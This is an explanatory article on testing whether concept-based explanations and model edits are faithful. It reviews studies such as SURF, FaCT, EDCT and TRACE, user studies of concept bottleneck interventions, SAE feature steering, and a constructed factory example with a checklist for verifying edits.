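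SURF may underrate some methods because it uses their importances as weights in a sum, which they aren't meant to be. CRAFT's importances measure how sensitive the output is to each concept, and ICE's come from TCAV, which reports how often a concept has a positive effect. Some of the error may therefore come from having the wrong scale. Scale can't explain all of it, because Kumar and Ahuja found that the surrogate also ranked the classes in a different order from the model, and an overall change of scale doesn't affect the order. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.366 for the SAE and at most 0.149 for the others.

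The results also depend on the network. On VGG11, an older image classifier, the SAE again had the lowest probability error, but that error was 0.567, almost three times its error on ResNet-50. The SAE's surrogate matched the network's top class for only 62.4% of pictures, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

### More concepts

An explanation with more concepts can contain more information about the model, but it takes longer to read. Developers have mostly chosen the number of concepts arbitrarily, such as 10 per class for ICE and 25 for CRAFT. When Kumar and Ahuja increased this number on the object task, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure. The SAE improved at first, then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they soon levelled off. It is reasonable to stop adding concepts when the improvement levels off.

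HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts and less faithful with many. Its developers had claimed, based on a deletion test, that it was more faithful in general.

SURF covers only the final layer, where a weighted sum can match the network's calculation exactly. Concepts from earlier layers affect the output in more complicated ways. The benchmark's networks are modest, and the largest kind is a standard vision transformer. SURF also doesn't measure whether people can understand an explanation. The perfect explanation in the test above was the network's own weights, which most readers couldn't interpret.

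For SAEs, researchers more often measure how accurately the features reconstruct the activations. Kumar and Ahuja point out that this doesn't show how much the reconstruction error will change the output, since a small error could affect the answer and a large one might not.

### Building the explanation into the network

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues avoid using a surrogate by changing the network. Their model, FaCT (NeurIPS 2025), is an image classifier with an SAE inserted into it. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so every decision passes through the SAE's features.

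To trace each feature's effect on the answer, they use *B-cos* layers. An ordinary layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the input, W holds the weights, b holds constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A B-cos layer has no constants and computes:

output = W̃(x) · x

The weights W̃(x) depend on the input and are larger when the input points in nearly the same direction as the layer's learned weights. For any one picture, a stack of these layers reduces to a single set of weights, so a class's raw score is exactly the sum of the features' contributions. In one picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" feature contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The same method shows which pixels activated a feature, and how much an early feature such as "curve" contributed to a later one such as "wheel".

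FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet was less than 3 percentage points below that of the same B-cos networks without SAEs. Processing 50,000 images took at most 112 seconds with an SAE, compared with 104 seconds without one.

Although the contributions add up exactly, deleting "yellow" may not lower the score by 4.3%. The weights depend on the input, so removing one feature can change the contributions of the others. An editor can use the contributions to see how FaCT reached a decision, but not to reliably predict the effect of an edit.

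Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the contributions with a deletion test on 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting features in order of contribution lowered the scores faster than using the importance measures from earlier methods, including CRAFT's. In early layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions because of a small set of features that were active in every picture and probably help to reconstruct the average activations. Deleting them may have disabled the network without revealing anything about a particular decision. When the researchers excluded these features from deletion, the collapse disappeared and FaCT's ranking still did best.

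In a study, 38 volunteers found FaCT's features much easier to interpret than the individual channels of a B-cos network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer features by about 0.5 on a five-point scale. Some features were still unreadable, and the researchers don't know whether a network without them could be as accurate.

FaCT can't explain an ordinary classifier that a hospital already uses. The hospital would have to replace it with a B-cos network and add the SAE.

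### Testing a model from the outside

Many people have no access to a model's activations. They can ask a chatbot what is in a picture and why it thinks so, but they can't check the explanation against the calculation. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, propose a test for this situation, called EDCT. (VLMs are vision-language models.) It works in four steps:

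1. Ask the model a question about a picture, then ask it to explain its answer. A language model extracts the visual features that the explanation cites.
2. Have an image editor change one cited feature and leave the rest of the picture alone.
3. Check with software that the edit changed the right area.
4. Ask the model the same question about the edited picture and have a language model judge the new answer and explanation.

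For example, a model labeled a picture as rugby and gave the ball's oval shape as the reason. When the researchers replaced the ball with a round football, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval.

The model's answer doesn't always have to change when a feature disappears. A model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen can still recognise the car without the headlights, but its explanation should no longer include them.

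Each edit i gets two marks of 0 or 1. *Answer consistency*, ACᵢ, is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture. *Explanation faithfulness*, EFᵢ, is 1 if the new explanation relies only on things that are still there. The *counterfactual consistency score* is the average of their product over the k edits:

CCS = (1/k) Σᵢ ACᵢ · EFᵢ

The researchers make up to two edits to each picture, the second on top of the first. If the model gives a suitable answer both times but cites a missing feature once, its score is 0.5.

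The table shows the results for 300 pictures. The first two columns cover the first edit, and the others give the CCS for all the pictures and for each kind.

| | AC | EF | CCS | Everyday scenes | Driving | 3D positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
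| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The best of these models failed about 40% of the time. All six scored lower on explanations than on answers, so they sometimes gave a suitable answer while citing something that was no longer there. The best models available in late 2026 are well ahead of these six and may do better.

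A model can fail even if its original explanation was true. It may have relied on the ball's shape, as its explanation stated, but then misperceived the new ball. This could partly explain the low scores on 3D positions, where models may have more trouble understanding the picture. Scoring the models' answers and explanations for the unedited pictures in the same way would help to separate false explanations from misperception.

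Ding and colleagues state that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. A model could describe the edited picture correctly even if it hadn't used the cited feature to reach its first answer.

The check on the edits is also loose, since an edit passes if it changes more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and less than 30% of those outside it. Still, when two people reviewed 128 edits, one agreed with the software about which were valid in 90% of cases and the other in 95%. The automatic consistency score matched theirs for 83 of the 88 edits that both people scored the same. However, using GPT-5.2 instead of a Qwen model to extract the features and judge the answers lowered Gemini's score from about 0.60 to 0.54.

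### Deleting sounds from a recording

Sound has an advantage for these tests because researchers can mix a recording from separate tracks, then remove one sound exactly by leaving out its track. Zhang, Li and Du (2026) used this in their TRACE test in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*. They asked eight audio-language models whether a particular sound was present in a mixture, then deleted that sound and each of the others in turn.

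TRACE requires the model's probabilities for "present" and "absent". It uses the margin:

M = log p(present) − log p(absent)

The margin should be lowest when the sound in question is missing. For a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B had a margin of 3.63 for the creak, or odds of about 38 to 1 that it was present. Removing the creak lowered the margin to 2.87 (18 to 1), but removing the footsteps and leaving the creak lowered it further, to 0.88 (about 2 to 1).

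The eight models gave 18,911 correct answers when the sound was present. In 27.3% of these cases, they still answered "present" after the researchers deleted the sound. A stricter cut-off could fix most of these mistakes, but 6.3% of the correct answers had margins in the wrong order, as with the creak, and no cut-off can fix those cases. The share with margins in the wrong order ranged from 3.2% to 15.6% across models. Among answers that stayed correct throughout, it rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the sound went from 5 decibels louder than the others to 5 decibels quieter.

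TRACE tests whether an answer depends on the right sound, but it doesn't test written explanations. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studied the reasoning that two audio models wrote before answering. Cutting this reasoning short, adding mistakes or replacing it with filler text often changed the answers, so the reasoning did influence them, but it was less closely tied to the sound. When the researchers replaced the recordings in one test set with silence, Audio Flamingo 3's new reasoning still scored 3.65 out of 5 for similarity to the original. Qwen2.5-Omni more often responded that it couldn't hear anything.

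The explanations from *VeriSpoof* (2026), a detector of synthetic speech, come closer to being editable. Its written reasons include where in the recording the synthetic speech occurs. Its developers edit this statement and check whether the model's decision changes to match. For example, if the edited reasons contain "no synthesized segment", the model should classify the recording as genuine. The developers trained the model to do this by reversing the stated location in 20% of the training examples with reasons, so they also test kinds of edits that it did not see in training.

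### Choosing a test

A team building a new model can use FaCT or a concept bottleneck, where the numbers shown in the explanation are part of the model's calculation. If the team already has a trained network and can read its activations, SURF is the better choice for concepts in the final layer. For earlier layers, the team can use a deletion test, provided it compares the result with random deletions and checks how much of each concept remains after the deletion.

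If a service returns probabilities with its answers, a user can run a test like TRACE on recordings mixed from separate tracks. This doesn't work for an ordinary street recording, because the user would first need software to separate the sounds, and that software might leave traces in the audio. If the service returns only text, EDCT is the most suitable of these tests for pictures. A user can find explanations that fail it, but a pass is not enough evidence to base a new rule on what the model says it used.

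## Making an edit and checking its effect

Even when an explanation matches the model, a person still has to understand it, choose a change and find out whether the change worked.

### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to predict which of four kinds of place an image classifier had chosen for a photograph. Participants ticked the concepts they could see from a list that included "bed" and "lamp", and software added up the weights of those concepts to give a score for each kind of place. A separate group saw ten example pictures for each kind of place instead of concepts.

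| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Typical time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Classifier's answer predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row is based on the place that scored highest given each person's ticks. The researchers used only photographs for which the dataset's concept labels led to the classifier's answer, so anyone who ticked the same concepts as the labels would have scored 100%. People missed more than a quarter of the concepts present even with a list of eight. When asked about length, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64.

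Some concepts are also hard for networks to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect concepts and compared them with a classifier for places. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for places. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, more than "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%) or "screen door" (9.6%). This makes it doubtful that a network recognises bathrooms by first detecting their screen doors, and a rule about screen doors would often be wrong.

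These results are much less encouraging than those of the 50-person comparison described by Yeh and colleagues, where concept scores worked almost perfectly. But those participants only had to tell apart two models that differed in one known way. An editor usually has a longer list of concepts and doesn't know in advance which one is causing the problem.

### Language models in place of human readers

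Studies with people are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on language models instead. A language model was given a classifier's most important concepts, and usually some texts with the classifier's answers, and then had to predict the classifier's answers to new texts without further explanation. Running 24,560 combinations of datasets, methods and prompts with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

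Non-negative matrix factorisation gave the most helpful concepts, followed by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and independent component analysis. Two older factorisation methods did worse than no explanation. The ranking was similar with two Gemini models as readers. However, all the classifiers worked on text, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

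In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues found that the language models often barely use the explanations when they are given the class names. One method described dentists with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", and another used "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the dentist class. But both methods averaged 71.2% across the prompts on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons.

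The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models scored above 70% after seeing only the task and the class names, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Simulated readers may therefore be useful for ruling out bad methods cheaply, but a good score from them is weak evidence that a person could edit the model.

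### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | What changes | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a score | The value of one concept | One case |
| Change a weight or rule | How the decision uses a concept | Every case |
| Delete a concept | Whether the decision can use the concept at all | Every case and every class |
| Redefine a concept | What the score responds to | Every rule that mentions the concept |
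| Steer a learned feature | Activations inside the running model | Every input while steering is on |

### Correcting one score for one case

Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by an expert who never made mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections by real people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in another, 342 identified sparrows as one of two species. Each model had only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and the researchers chose items so that the model was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often the participants were right.

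| | No help | Model's answer | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. On birds, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw just the model's answer.

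About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, just significantly better than that of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). But people who try out changes may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding participants who never changed a concept made no difference on emails. However, the email concepts were more subjective, so careful people may have had less to gain from them.

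Participants mostly changed scores that were wrong, but on birds they changed only 33% of the wrong scores, along with 5% of the correct ones. The researchers picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, so people would probably catch fewer errors in ordinary photographs.

Experts don't always use corrections either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, using a model with 22 concepts. Five of them changed no scores, and only 14 of the 93 changes the others made altered the model's diagnosis. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often, but their accuracy did not improve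 significantly. Making corrections often increased their trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

### Changing a weight or rule for every case

Correcting one score doesn't affect the next case, so to fix a repeated error, a person has to change a rule, as CoExplain's users did, or a weight. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran an early test of changing weights in 2022 with their post-hoc concept bottleneck models. They trained models on photographs with a misleading clue. For example, every keyboard in the training photographs appeared with a cat, but none in the test photographs did.

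Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers each edited models for nine such cases. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which weights to set to zero. They didn't know what the misleading clue was and got no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they removed between three and four concepts in 34 seconds.

| | Accuracy on the affected class |
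|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0% |
| Random concepts removed | 60.4% |
| Concepts chosen by participants | 71.9% |
| Concepts chosen using the test answers | 74.0% |
| Model retrained on photographs like the test ones | 82.4% |

This is good evidence that people can find a misleading concept in a short list of weights. Every participant improved the average accuracy, although only eight improved it in all nine cases. The main weakness is that the figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits made the model worse at recognising other classes.

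Setting a weight to zero can also leave a class with too little total weight to outscore other classes. Suppose the weights for "keyboard" are 3 for "cat", 1 for "keys" and 1 for "desk". Removing "cat" lowers the total from 5 to 2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues restored the total by multiplying the remaining weights, in this example by 2.5. In a separate test on ten misleading clues they already knew about, removing the concept alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling as well raised it to 75.0%. Most of the gain came from strengthening the other concepts, which an editor may not have intended.

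Some of these models have a side channel that bypasses the concepts, and this can also weaken an edit. In the test with known clues, accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points with the side channel and 9.3 without it. But in the user study the gains were almost equal, at 9.4 points with it and 9.9 without.

### Deleting a spurious concept

A concept that has no legitimate use can be deleted from the whole model. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The remaining concepts may still contain information from the deleted one, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it never learned to use better ones.

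They tested deletion on Waterbirds, a dataset of images that mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" and "forest". The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst group for Waterbirds and for MetaShift, another dataset with misleading clues. The PIP-Net model represents each concept by typical image patches instead of words.

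| | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Deleted, then CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but made the post-hoc models much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc models had only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so few useful ones remained after deletion.

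After ordinary retraining, the model often relied on backgrounds again through different concepts. The post-hoc model's five most important concepts had included "lake" for water birds and "forest" for land birds. After people deleted the background concepts and the researchers retrained the model, "water" and "bamboo" appeared in the lists. The training pictures hadn't changed, so backgrounds were still an easy way to predict the label.

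CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, makes the background less useful during retraining:

1. It scores every training picture for the deleted concepts.
2. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the picture gets a training weight of η / (1 − η).
3. It mixes images of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight pictures without changing their labels.
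4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered pictures.

A water bird on a beach is typical of the real data, so the classifier might give it an η of 0.2 and therefore a weight of 0.25. A water bird in a forest might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. The rare picture then counts 16 times as much as the common one, so the model gains less by relying on the background.

The improvement on Waterbirds was large but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points for the post-hoc model. The method also assumes that a deleted concept is irrelevant to every class, so it can't express a rule such as "water may count for boats but not for birds".

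*Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a way to remove a concept without fully retraining the model. The method estimates the parameters the model would have had if trained without that concept. But an accurate estimate would also reproduce the flaws of ordinary retraining. If the background still helps predict the labels in the training data, the estimated model may also use "water" in place of "lake".

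### Redefining a concept

Sometimes a rule is right but the concept score it uses measures the wrong thing. An ornithologist may want "yellow belly" to exclude white feathers that look yellow at sunset. Changing a weight can't make this distinction, so someone has to relabel examples and retrain the concept's detector. Every rule that includes "yellow belly" then uses the new meaning.

Little evidence supports this kind of edit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention earlier work that edited a classifier to treat a snowy road as a road, but none of the user studies above asked people to redefine a concept.

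Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest that redefining a concept could have large side effects. For each of 32 concepts, such as "box" and "ceiling", they made one vector from each of two collections of labelled pictures. The vectors detected their concepts fairly well within their own collections, but each concept's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, or an angle of about 85 degrees. New examples can therefore change a score far more than the editor intended, even if the concept's name stays the same. After redefining a concept, an editor should compare the old and new scores on the same pictures and recheck any thresholds.

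### Steering a learned feature

Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direction that detects a concept can't necessarily be used to change that concept alone. The strength of steering also matters. In the AudioSAE study, strong steering almost destroyed Whisper's ability to transcribe speech.

Researchers usually check a feature's name by steering the feature at one strength and seeing whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of strengths on three small text-only language models. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model wrote sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they named it "AI self-disclaimer". When they turned the feature up, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and at a higher strength to zero, which should not have happened if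 the name described the feature's effect. The model began to write like a philosopher in contemplation instead.

Most of the steered Qwen answers were repetitive, which makes the effect of the edit hard to judge. Results were clearer for a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, where the edited text stayed fluent. When the researchers turned this feature down, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share in which the model referred to itself as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. The feature's name described when it was active but didn't cover all of its effects.

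This doesn't show how often names fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch, partly because strong steering had already damaged the text. They did not test models that handle images or sound, but Kulkarni and colleagues' results for a vision-language model also suggest that a clear name is a poor guide to a feature's effect.

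Edits that are harmless alone can cause damage together. Turning down any one of three Qwen features left its tomato soup recipe intact, but turning down all three by the same amount sometimes replaced the ingredients with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with all three features turned down, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random changes of similar size, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage.

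In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used steering to make LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, decline questions that it can't answer from a picture. They found three features associated with correctly choosing "Unanswerable" and three associated with correctly answering. While the model processed the question, they turned up the first three and turned down the other three. They steered more strongly when features linked to abstaining were already active.

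On UNK-VQA, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer rose from 33.2% to 50.3%. The share of answerable questions it got right fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. A simple instruction to abstain when in doubt raised the share of unanswerable questions declined to 93.8%, but lowered the share of answerable questions answered correctly to 6.1%.

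The table compares steering with methods that reject answers when the model seems uncertain. The first row shows the harmonic mean of the two percentages, an average that is low if either is low. The other rows show how often the model both answered a normal question correctly and declined its unanswerable counterpart.

| | No steering | Steering without an SAE | Steering SAE features | Best uncertainty method |
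|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2% | 38.2% | 38.7% | 37.3% |
| Correct option missing | 24.6% | 25.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 40.0% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Question doesn't fit the picture | 53.4% | 54.8% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

SAE features improved on the unsteered model in all four rows, but uncertainty methods did better than SAE features in two. On UNK-VQA, steering with the SAE was only 0.5 percentage points better than steering without one. The simpler methods are also worth trying for someone who wants a more cautious model.

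### An edit that removes two-thirds of an effect

The following example is constructed, and its numbers are invented. A factory's fault detector uses a photograph and a sound recording of each machine. It calculates:

fault score = 1.5 × blue casing + 1.2 × visible rust + 2.0 × grinding noise

The detector reports a fault when the score is above 1.6. In the training data, most of the faulty machines came from an old batch with blue casings, so the model learned to count a blue casing as evidence of a fault. A reviewer notices this and changes the weight of "blue casing" from 1.5 to 0.

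The formula no longer includes colour, but colour still affects the fault score through leakage. The rusty machines in the training photographs were also mostly blue, and the "visible rust" score rises by 0.6 whenever the casing is blue. Blue originally added 1.5 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2.22 to the fault score. After the edit, it still adds 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the reviewer has removed 1.5 / 2.22, or about 68%, of its effect.

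To find this out, the reviewer can recolour the casing blue in a photograph of a grey machine and keep everything else the same, including the recording.

| | Grey casing | Recoloured blue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue casing" score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Visible rust" score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| "Grinding noise" score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fault score before the edit | 1.12 | 3.34 | 2.22 |
| Fault score after the edit | 1.12 | 1.84 | 0.72 |

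After the edit, the detector still reports a fault in the blue version and none in the grey one, so the edit did not work. If it had, the last difference would be zero. Changing the "blue casing" score by hand would not have revealed the problem, because the rust score would have stayed the same.

The reviewer should repeat the test on many photographs, including some of machines without rust. Real rust might be easier to see against blue paint, but a clean machine should get a low rust score in any colour. Recolouring some casings a different shade of grey would also help, because the image editor might leave marks that affect the score.

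A weight of −0.72 for "blue casing" would cancel the remaining effect in this example. But blue would then appear to count as evidence against a fault, and the correction would work only for machines whose rust score rose by exactly 0.6. Retraining the rust detector on recoloured photographs, with the rust labels unchanged, would address the cause.

Recolouring can't reveal a bias in the sound. If the blue machines also have an older motor that hums, the "grinding noise" score may respond to the hum. The reviewer could check this by comparing the scores for recordings of healthy machines with old and new motors.

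### A checklist for edits

These checks are in this order because there is little point in measuring the side effects of an edit that didn't work. The reviewer should keep a copy of the old model for comparison and set aside test cases that weren't used to choose the edit.

1. **Check the intended change.** Alter the relevant property in the input, as in the recolouring test, and compare the outputs of the old and new models. For a corrected rule, include cases on both sides of its threshold. For a steered feature, try several strengths and compare the results with random changes of the same size.

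2. **Look for unintended changes.** Run both models on the same cases and examine every case where the answer changed, including those in classes that the edit shouldn't affect. If there are several edits, test them together as well as separately. With a model that writes text, someone should read a sample of its answers, because standard checks for broken text can miss repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks reported no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

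3. **Measure accuracy on held-out data.** Report accuracy for each group as well as overall. When people deleted the background concepts from the post-hoc model for Waterbirds, average accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 61.2%, but accuracy on the worst group fell by almost half. The factory's test set needs healthy blue machines and faulty grey ones, even if they are rare. Accuracy on data like the old training set may fall after a good edit, because the misleading clue really did help there.

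4. **Check whether the edit survives retraining.** Retrain the model with the edit in place, preferably several times from different random starting values, and repeat the first three checks. Locking the weight of "blue casing" at 0 isn't enough. If retraining raised the weight of "visible rust" from 1.2 to 2.0, blue would again add 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the fault score. The team would then need to repair the rust detector, or change the training data so that colour no longer predicts faults.
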